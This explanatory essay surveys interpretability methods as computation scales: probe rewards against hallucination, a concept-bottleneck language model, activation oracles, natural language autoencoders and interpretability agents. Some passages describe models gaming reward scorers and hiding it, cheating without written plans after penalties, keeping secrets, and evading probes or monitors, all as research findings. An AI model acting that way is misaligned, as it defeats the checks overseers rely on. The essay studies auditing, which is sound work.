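Goodfire has published one experiment in detail. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, tried to stop Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, from making up facts. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each answer, and checking facts is slow and expensive. The team replaced most of the checking with probes:

1. Gemma answered questions that call for long, factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, marked which claims were false, with the help of web search. The team trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict these marks.
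2. One probe finds the factual claims in a new answer, and a second estimates how likely each is to be false.
3. If a claim looks false, Gemma has to decide whether to keep it, retract it or correct it.
4. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections. The reward is the probe's score multiplied by ratings for clarity and relevance.

A model trained on a probe's score could learn to change its activations to raise that score without improving its answers. To prevent this, the team ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it read the trained model's text. The trained model could then raise its score only by writing different text.

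The full system, with probes picking the best of 32 attempted corrections, cut hallucinations by 58%. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims, and 13 came from fixing or retracting individual claims. The remaining 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. Much of this didn't need reinforcement learning. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's summary of the experiment, reports that inserting corrections from the untrained model gave a 24.9% reduction through this effect on later text.

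The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer on average, against 63.6 before, so it didn't achieve this by saying less. Its scores on ten standard benchmarks changed by two points at most. But the probes caught only 56% of the false claims, and the model handled 42% of those badly. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final marks, so any mistakes it made consistently would count as successes. The team checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

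The probes made training much cheaper. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. Using the probes to select from 256 attempts also succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than asking Gemma to grade its own corrections in words. Gemma's activations evidently contained information about its mistakes that it didn't use when it graded itself. As with AlphaZero, a successful probe shows only that the information is there, which is enough for a reward.

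Other attempts have gone worse, and they show that a good predictor of success can be a bad reward. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford student project, trained a model with half a billion parameters on arithmetic puzzles. A simple probe could identify correct solutions almost perfectly, but performance collapsed when they added the probe to the reward. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* reports a similar result with a robot. Features from a sparse autoencoder correlated with the robot's success, and a program could easily find actions that scored highly on them, but choosing those actions didn't make the robot more successful.

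### Goodfire's use of the bitter lesson

Goodfire argues that it is on the right side of the bitter lesson because intentional design applies additional computation, in the form of a language model's judgement, to backpropagation, the most general procedure in neural network training. As language models improve, so should their choices about what a network learns. Goodfire's essay predicts a "dramatically better return to scale", meaning that a developer would get much more out of each additional unit of computation.

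That is a prediction of a capability gain. McGrath told The Cognitive Revolution that if a model could learn from one example what now takes it 100, a fixed computing budget would go about 100 times as far. People who worry about capability spillover fear this kind of effect, but Goodfire openly seeks it as part of its alignment work. Some people draw a conclusion from Sutton's essay that reassures them about spillover, and Goodfire draws nearly the opposite one.

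Goodfire has a commercial interest in this claim, because customers and investors would have little reason to pay for a method that the next increase in computation would make obsolete. The company advertises a "platform for intentional model design", and its chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, said its contracts start in the seven figures. In early 2026 it raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation.

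The published evidence doesn't yet test the claim. Prasad and colleagues trained only one model on one problem, and the benchmark scores show no general gain in ability. McGrath said that some of the techniques currently add substantially to the cost of training. The saving on rewards is real, but Sutton's argument about falling prices applies to it. If the price of computation halves every two years, then in about 13 years Gemini's checks will cost as little as the probes do now. That is long enough for the saving to matter a great deal, but it isn't evidence that the benefit grows with scale. Testing that would require training models of several sizes with and without intentional design and comparing how quickly they improve.

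### A language model built around named concepts

Guide Labs, another company, has run tests of this kind on a different method. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) object that most interpretability research tries to explain networks that were not trained to be explainable. They instead built human-readable concepts into the network's design.

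Their main model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters. Most of it is a transformer that learns by filling in hidden words. Just before the output, the designers added a concept module, which splits the transformer's final activations $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon$$

The first part, $\hat k$, is a weighted sum of directions for named concepts. The second, $\hat u$, is a similar sum for about three times as many unnamed concepts, which the network learns on its own. The last part, $\varepsilon$, is the remainder. The output step is linear, so the score for each possible next word is exactly the sum of the contributions from these parts. For example, a score of 7 for "goal" might consist of 4 from the concept of football, 2 from unnamed concepts and 1 from the remainder.

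The team couldn't find a suitable list of concepts, so they built software to make one. A language model wrote about 500 million short tags for 44 million passages of text. The software sorted the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 groups and discarded the incoherent ones. The language model named the remaining groups, and the software merged those that meant nearly the same thing, leaving 33,732 concepts. Another model then labelled about 1.5 trillion tokens of text with these concepts, and training rewarded the network for recognising them.

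The guarantee covers only the concept module, which shows which concepts led to a word. The transformer that determines which concepts are present is as hard to read as any other. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the whole model understandable.

### What the concepts cost as computation grows

If Sutton's pattern held here, the concept module would hold the network back more and more as computation grew. Madsen and colleagues tested this with two kinds of network, one that predicts the next word and one that fills in hidden words. They trained each with and without the concept module, at many sizes, over a thousandfold range of computation. They then fitted a curve to the lowest loss $L$ that each design reached with computation $C$:

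$$L \propto C^{\alpha}$$

A more negative $\alpha$ means that the loss falls faster. The fitted values imply the following improvements over the whole range:

| Design | $\alpha$ | Fall in loss with 1,000 times the computation |
|---|---|---|
| Next word | −0.060 | 34% |
| Next word, with concepts | −0.070 | 38% |
| Hidden words | −0.053 | 31% |
| Hidden words, with concepts | −0.072 | 39% |

The designs with concepts improved faster in both cases, but this doesn't show that concepts help large models, because much of the difference came from a handicap in the small models that shrank with scale. The list of concepts stayed the same size throughout, so the module made up about 89% of the smallest model's parameters, and these models did badly for their size. The module makes up 4% of Steerling-8B and would be under 1% of the largest current models. Madsen and colleagues conclude that readability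 imposes a small, fixed performance penalty that doesn't grow with scale. The evidence that the penalty doesn't grow is stronger than the evidence that it is small and fixed, because a fixed penalty wouldn't change the slope.

Steerling-8B had a loss of 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 predicted from the small models. The team compared it with other open models of similar size, which all used between 2 and 16 times as much computation. The table gives average scores on seven tests for the base models, and on six partly different tests for the models after training to follow instructions.

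| Model | Base model | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction training, Steerling-8B scores about 11% below the average of the other models, including Gemma 7B, which scored 60.4 as a base model. After instruction training, it scores about 26% below the others' average. The other models are also fairly old, with none released after early 2025.

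This comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the concepts. Steerling-8B had less computation, and Madsen and colleagues attribute some of its weaknesses to other decisions, such as hiding too many words late in training and including too little mathematics and code. There is no comparison with an 8-billion-parameter model that had the same data and training but no concept module.

The readable parts of the model mostly improved with scale. Larger models recognised the named concepts more accurately and sent more of each prediction through the concept module. In Steerling-8B that share reached 88%, including both named and unnamed concepts.

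Controlling the model through its concepts was harder than reading them. When the team strengthened concepts in the first full version of the model, about a third of the less common ones never became active. Asking for a concept in the prompt worked better overall, because strengthening it directly made the text less fluent. After the team briefly trained the model to respond to such changes, strengthening concepts worked about as well as prompting had.

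### Where human knowledge enters

One could argue that human knowledge plays no important role in either method. Goodfire's features come from a trained network. Guide Labs' concepts come largely from clustering, and almost two-fifths of them concern science because the training text does. If a language model already learns from human writing, as Rogers points out, a list of concepts extracted from that writing adds nothing new.

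But people made choices in both projects. Guide Labs' researchers wrote just over a hundred entries themselves, covering tones, demographic groups and topics related to alignment. They also decided what kinds of tag the software should look for, how many groups it should form, and which groups were too incoherent to keep. The names matter less, since the network would learn the same direction for "football" if the label were a number. Learning depends on which passages are grouped together, and language models decided most cases using rules that people wrote.

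Madsen and colleagues write that their architecture builds in the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent each concept as a direction. This is the design's strongest assumption. McGrath told The Cognitive Revolution that it misses some of the structure in networks. The days of the week, for example, tend to lie around a circle, and seven unrelated directions wouldn't show that they form a cycle. The transformer can still use circles internally, but the concept module can't show them to a reader as circles.

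Steerling-8B does fairly well on the rough test of whether a larger network could learn to ignore the addition, because it can put what the list of named concepts misses into unnamed concepts or the remainder. When the team tried removing the remainder in a smaller model, so that every prediction had to go through the concepts, performance fell enough that they put it back. But they penalise the network for relying on the remainder, and 33,732 named concepts are very few if Amodei is right that even a small model may contain a billion.

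Sutton describes researchers who built knowledge into their systems because it improved them in the short term. Guide Labs did so to make a model readable, and accepted lower performance from the start, so it isn't making that mistake. The bitter lesson gives some reason to expect that a less constrained rival will be stronger, but we can't use it to decide whether readability is worth the difference.

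Goodfire's claim that it doesn't hard-wire human ideas is persuasive for the pirate example, because "Don't talk like a pirate" states a preference and assumes nothing about how arithmetic works. The claim is less persuasive for the phrases beginning with "So". Goodfire calls these irrelevant to the lesson, but in a worked sum, "so" often introduces a conclusion, and a model that learned to ignore it might lose something useful for reasoning. Deciding which parts of an example matter relies on a theory of the subject, and Sutton expects such theories to hold systems back.

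Giving the decision to a language model helps, because more computation can improve its theory but not a fixed list. It doesn't remove the problem, since the language model still chooses among features that the sparse autoencoder found and follows principles that people wrote. The critics are therefore right that any list of concepts chosen by people is built-in knowledge, but some lists do more harm than others. A filter that removes an occasional bad habit leaves nearly everything else to training. Goodfire's long-term aim is a filter that decides what a model may learn from every example, which would leave much less to training.

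### Training on the signals that should serve as a check

Many safety researchers also object that training on interpretability signals makes the tools less useful for checking the model. Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* proposes using interpretability as a test set, so that developers can examine a finished model with tools that weren't used to train it. If a model was trained to score well on a tool, a good score could mean that the model has improved or that it has the same fault in a form the tool can't detect.

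OpenAI's researchers found that penalising a model for planning to cheat in its written reasoning reduced cheating at first, but later the model cheated without writing down the plan. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls this kind of training "the most forbidden technique". Critics of intentional design argue that choosing among labelled parts of an update doesn't solve the problem, because training can still act on parts that are unlabelled or mislabelled.

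Goodfire acknowledges the tension and suggests using different tools for training and testing. Training tools run all the time, so they have to use little compute, while testing tools can be slow and thorough because developers need them only before release. Goodfire concedes that this is hypothetical so far, and that the tools may not be fully independent. The most successful ones share an assumption about how networks represent things, so a model that learned to evade one might evade others too.

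The company also points out that the reward probes worked as well on the trained Gemma as on the frozen copy, so changing the answers was apparently easier for the model than changing its representations. McGrath told The Cognitive Revolution that with longer training the answers became incoherent before the probes failed. Prasad and colleagues say that more training could still change this.

Guide Labs' concept readings have a related weakness, since the network trains on those labels too. A concept called "sports" could come to carry hidden information about gender, to use an example from Madsen and colleagues. The calculated contribution of "sports" to each word would still be correct, but the name would mislead anyone auditing the model for bias. The team reduces this risk by using the correct labels instead of the network's own predictions during part of training.

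Goodfire's executives don't yet recommend their methods for the most serious cases. McGrath said that developers shouldn't use them to train a frontier model at the current level of understanding, and Balsam said he wouldn't use them to make a model less deceptive. Reducing made-up facts is a safer first use, because developers can search the web to check whether the model has improved or has only learned to avoid detection by the probe. They have no comparable way to check whether a model is trying to deceive them.

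## Using trained models to interpret other models

Goodfire and Guide Labs already rely on software to find and name most of their concepts, because there are far too many for people to do it. Some researchers apply the bitter lesson to interpretability and want to train models to do all of the interpretation. Analysis by hand takes more human labour as networks grow, so they expect interpreters that improve with data and computation to outperform it.

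### Steinhardt's proposal

Jacob Steinhardt of the research organisation Transluce made this case in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025). He proposes three steps:

1. Choose a task that an AI system can do well only if it has learned something important about a network's internals, such as predicting the network's behaviour from its activations.
2. Train an AI assistant on that task with a large amount of data.
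3. Make what the assistant has learned readable to people, for instance by forcing the information through a narrow channel.

Steinhardt writes that this approach "feels most aligned with the bitter lesson", because developers can improve the assistant just by giving it more computation and data.

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, tried this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, with Steinhardt as a co-author. Their interpreter has two parts. The encoder holds 32,768 directions, each of which serves as a concept. For each token it measures how strongly Llama's activations $a$ point along each direction, keeps the 16 strongest and sets the rest to zero:

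$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b)$$

The decoder is a copy of Llama with some extra trainable parameters. It receives only $a'$ and a question about Llama, which it has to answer. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it has to keep information that is useful for many different questions.

Most of the training needs no human labels. The team split web text into sequences of three 16-token pieces. Llama processed the first two, the encoder compressed its activations on the second, and the decoder was trained to predict the third from the compressed activations. The team then froze the encoder and trained the decoder on questions about what Llama assumed about its users. Separate software described each of the encoder's concepts based on the texts that activate it most.

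One of their tests involved Llama's well-known tendency to answer that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The encoder reduced Llama's activations on such questions to a few concepts, and date-related concepts were among the strongest in over 90% of cases. When the researchers asked the decoder which non-numerical concepts Llama was considering, it mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time. That would explain the mistake, since 9/11 comes after 9/9 in a calendar. Earlier research had found that suppressing Llama's date-related neurons corrects the error, so in this case there is independent evidence that the decoder's answer is right.

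Another result is harder to check. Llama usually cites the user's safety when it refuses to explain how to build a bomb. The decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time when asked whether Llama was more concerned about the user or itself. A concept related to legal contexts was among the strongest in 48 of 50 refusals, but its description also covers full stops and references to future events, so it may be active in a lot of harmless text.

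The evidence that this approach scales is mixed. The decoder kept improving with more training data, but the encoder's concepts stopped becoming much easier to interpret somewhere between 72 and 144 million tokens, which is very little data. The narrow channel lets people check the answers, but it can also make the decoder less accurate. On one kind of jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into giving forbidden help), the decoder recognised what Llama was about to do more than three times as often when the researchers removed the channel.

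### Oracles and autoencoders

Other interpreter models don't use a list of concepts. An activation oracle is a copy of a language model that researchers fine-tune to answer questions about the original model's activations. They replace placeholder tokens in the prompt with the activations and add a question in plain English.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples of tasks that included answering questions about a model's instructions, classifying texts, and predicting the words before or after the activations. They tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one test, based on the game Taboo, the model gives hints about a secret word without stating it. In another, the model follows coded instructions in its prompt without revealing them. The oracles' training included no activations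 from models like these.

More training data and more varied training data both improved results. Ten of the 12 combinations of model and test gave their best results with the fullest mixture of training tasks. Adding a new kind of task improved most results even when the number of examples stayed the same. These findings roughly fit the bitter lesson.

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to audit Claude Opus 4.6, describe a model's activations without needing a question. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a short text, and a second copy, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from that text alone. Both are trained to make the recovered activation match the original closely. The researchers score the match on the same kind of scale as the AlphaZero probes, where 1 is perfect, and their autoencoders reached between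 0.6 and 0.8. Each tenfold increase in training steps raised the score by roughly the same amount.

The hardest test in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because it had learned that the scoring system favored this. An AI agent had to find the motive behind dozens of such habits without access to the training data. The last row of this table gives the success rates.

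| Test | Trained interpreter | Best result from the methods compared |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a jailbreak disguised as a dream | 50% (concept decoder) | under 30% |
| Finding the secret word in Taboo | 21% (oracle) | 4% |
| Finding the coded instruction | 59% (oracle) | 52% |
| Finding the hidden motive | 12–15% (autoencoder) | under 3% |

The comparison for Taboo and the coded instructions is with earlier tools that read activations. Karvonen and colleagues also compared their oracles with methods that only prompt the model, and a prompting method did better than the oracles on one of their three secret-keeping tests.

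The interpreters extract information that other tools miss, but they fail most of the time on two of the four tests. The last test deliberately withheld the training data from the agent. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues let the agent search the documents from which the model had learned about the scoring flaws, searching worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.

### Invented answers

A language model trained to answer questions will usually produce an answer whether or not the activations contain one. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda describe the promise of activation oracles as "interpretability via the bitter lesson" in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026), then report how badly the oracles did on more realistic tasks. They tested the released oracle for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model:

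- While Qwen worked on a problem about arranging plates in a circle, the oracle's answer was that it was considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA".
- The oracle was supposed to predict the results of arithmetic problems just before Qwen wrote them. It kept answering 10 or 12, even when the correct answer was −8,369.
- Across a range of problems, 49.4% of its answers were too vague or generic to be useful.

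In another experiment, the researchers gave Qwen either a complete puzzle or one with a key fact missing, and showed the oracle activations from identical words in both cases. If the oracle had been detecting Qwen's confusion, its answers should have differed, but it gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases. In tests on topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle answered about as well, or better, without activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version, attributes this to what the oracle had learned in training.

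Autoencoders have a similar problem. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether one could help a monitor tell true descriptions from false ones. He used the reconstructor as the judge, which favours the autoencoder because a human monitor can't compare descriptions with the actual activation. The judge chose the true description over descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative differed by a single false claim, it chose correctly in 60.2% of 35 comparisons, which is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected by chance. Training explains the difference, since it rewards descriptions that let the reconstructor recover the activation but doesn't require them to rule out similar false ones.

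More training doesn't necessarily fix this. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tracked several versions of the method on tests modelled on auditing. All the scores rose during the first 100 training steps, but some then fell even though reconstruction kept improving, including those for identifying when a book was written and how the model was solving a mathematics problem. Rewarding true claims briefly at the end of training made the texts more accurate, but longer training on that reward made them vague. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, report that a richer training signal kept the gains in usefulness while slowing the growth in invented details.

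These results complicate the comparison with the bitter lesson. More computation improves a model's score on whatever measure it is trained on, but researchers don't yet have a way to measure whether an explanation is true. Chess programs didn't have this problem, because the rules determine who has won.

Much of the recent progress has also come from people's design choices. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) raised the average score on a set of tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is guessing, without more training data. They did this by writing better practice questions, supplying activations from more layers and inserting them more strongly. Their oracles still often invent answers. Asking the same question repeatedly helps. On one version of Taboo, single answers were right 46.6% of the time, but when at least eight of ten attempts agreed,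 the shared answer was right 94.3% of the time. Only about a fifth of the questions produced that much agreement.

### AI agents as interpretability researchers

Another way to apply the lesson is to give a general-purpose AI agent the existing tools and let it do the research. Barez and colleagues describe agents that choose among probes, sparse autoencoders and methods for finding circuits, and that can examine a network far more systematically than people working by hand. But they note that activation oracles have not given such agents a clear advantage.

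*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether an AI system could predict if a particular edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, then checked the predictions by making the edits. Three tools that read activations gave no improvement over reading the transcript alone, even after Claude Fable 5 spent a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool. The same kinds of tools had clearly helped, though, with models trained to have one narrow, hidden habit.

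A strong model that reads the text is a serious competitor to a trained interpreter, and arguably the more general method. Bazzani and Mossing found that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model could report a writer's native language more accurately from an autoencoder's descriptions of Qwen's activations than from the essay itself. Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the essay, was much more accurate than Qwen with either input. But reading the text may not be enough if a model is hiding something, which is the case auditors care about most.

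The agents' research is also hard to judge. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) examines agents that design and run their own experiments on circuits. Their explanations seemed to match those of human experts, but this hid problems with the evaluation, partly because the correct answer is often unknown. One remedy is to test agents on networks whose circuits researchers already know, as *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) does for part of its benchmark.

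### Trained interpreters and capability spillover

A trained interpreter follows Sutton's advice that the search for good approximations should be done "by our methods, not by us". People who cite Sutton to answer the worry about spillover assume that people produce insight slowly and that growing computation outpaces it. This fairly describes tracing circuits by hand. But if learning produces the insight, and more computation produces more of it, Sutton's essay gives no reason to expect insight to plateau. The interpreter is often a copy of the model it explains, so it may improve as models do. Bauer and colleagues also think the approach may scale well as models become more capable.

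Hendrycks and Hiscott's complexity argument is also weaker here, because a trained interpreter can answer one question at a time without anyone having to hold a full explanation in mind.

Chan's version of the reply holds up better because it concerns the structure people add to networks and doesn't depend on how they got the idea. But better interpreters could suggest many more ideas to try, which would make it more likely that at least one lasts.

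An interpreter model's answer can be useful to an auditor without helping anyone design a better model. Karvonen and colleagues say that their oracles give up mechanistic understanding in exchange for a simple way to ask questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their autoencoders can't yet show which algorithms a model implements. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) similarly objects that a description may pick out the right internal state without establishing what that state does to the output. *Would this change your answer?* found that the autoencoder's text contained an explicit causal claim for only 0.6% of the edits that changed behaviour.

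Suppose an interpreter reads a model's activations after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and correctly reports that the model predicts "sat". That might be enough for an auditor, but it doesn't explain how transformers use induction heads to find the word. H3's designers needed to know how transformers do this so that they could test other networks for the same ability. Training doesn't reward oracles or autoencoders for discovering that mechanism.

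Other training tasks could reward an agent for learning something about how a network's parts work, which is closer to what a designer needs. Huang and colleagues suggest training an agent to find the neurons responsible for a behaviour, and scoring it on whether removing them changes that behaviour and leaves others alone.

Developers can also benefit without learning anything about design. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had inferred from very slight evidence that the user was a native speaker of that language. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. Finding such errors makes a model better, and a developer with enough computation could have agents search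 all the training data for them.
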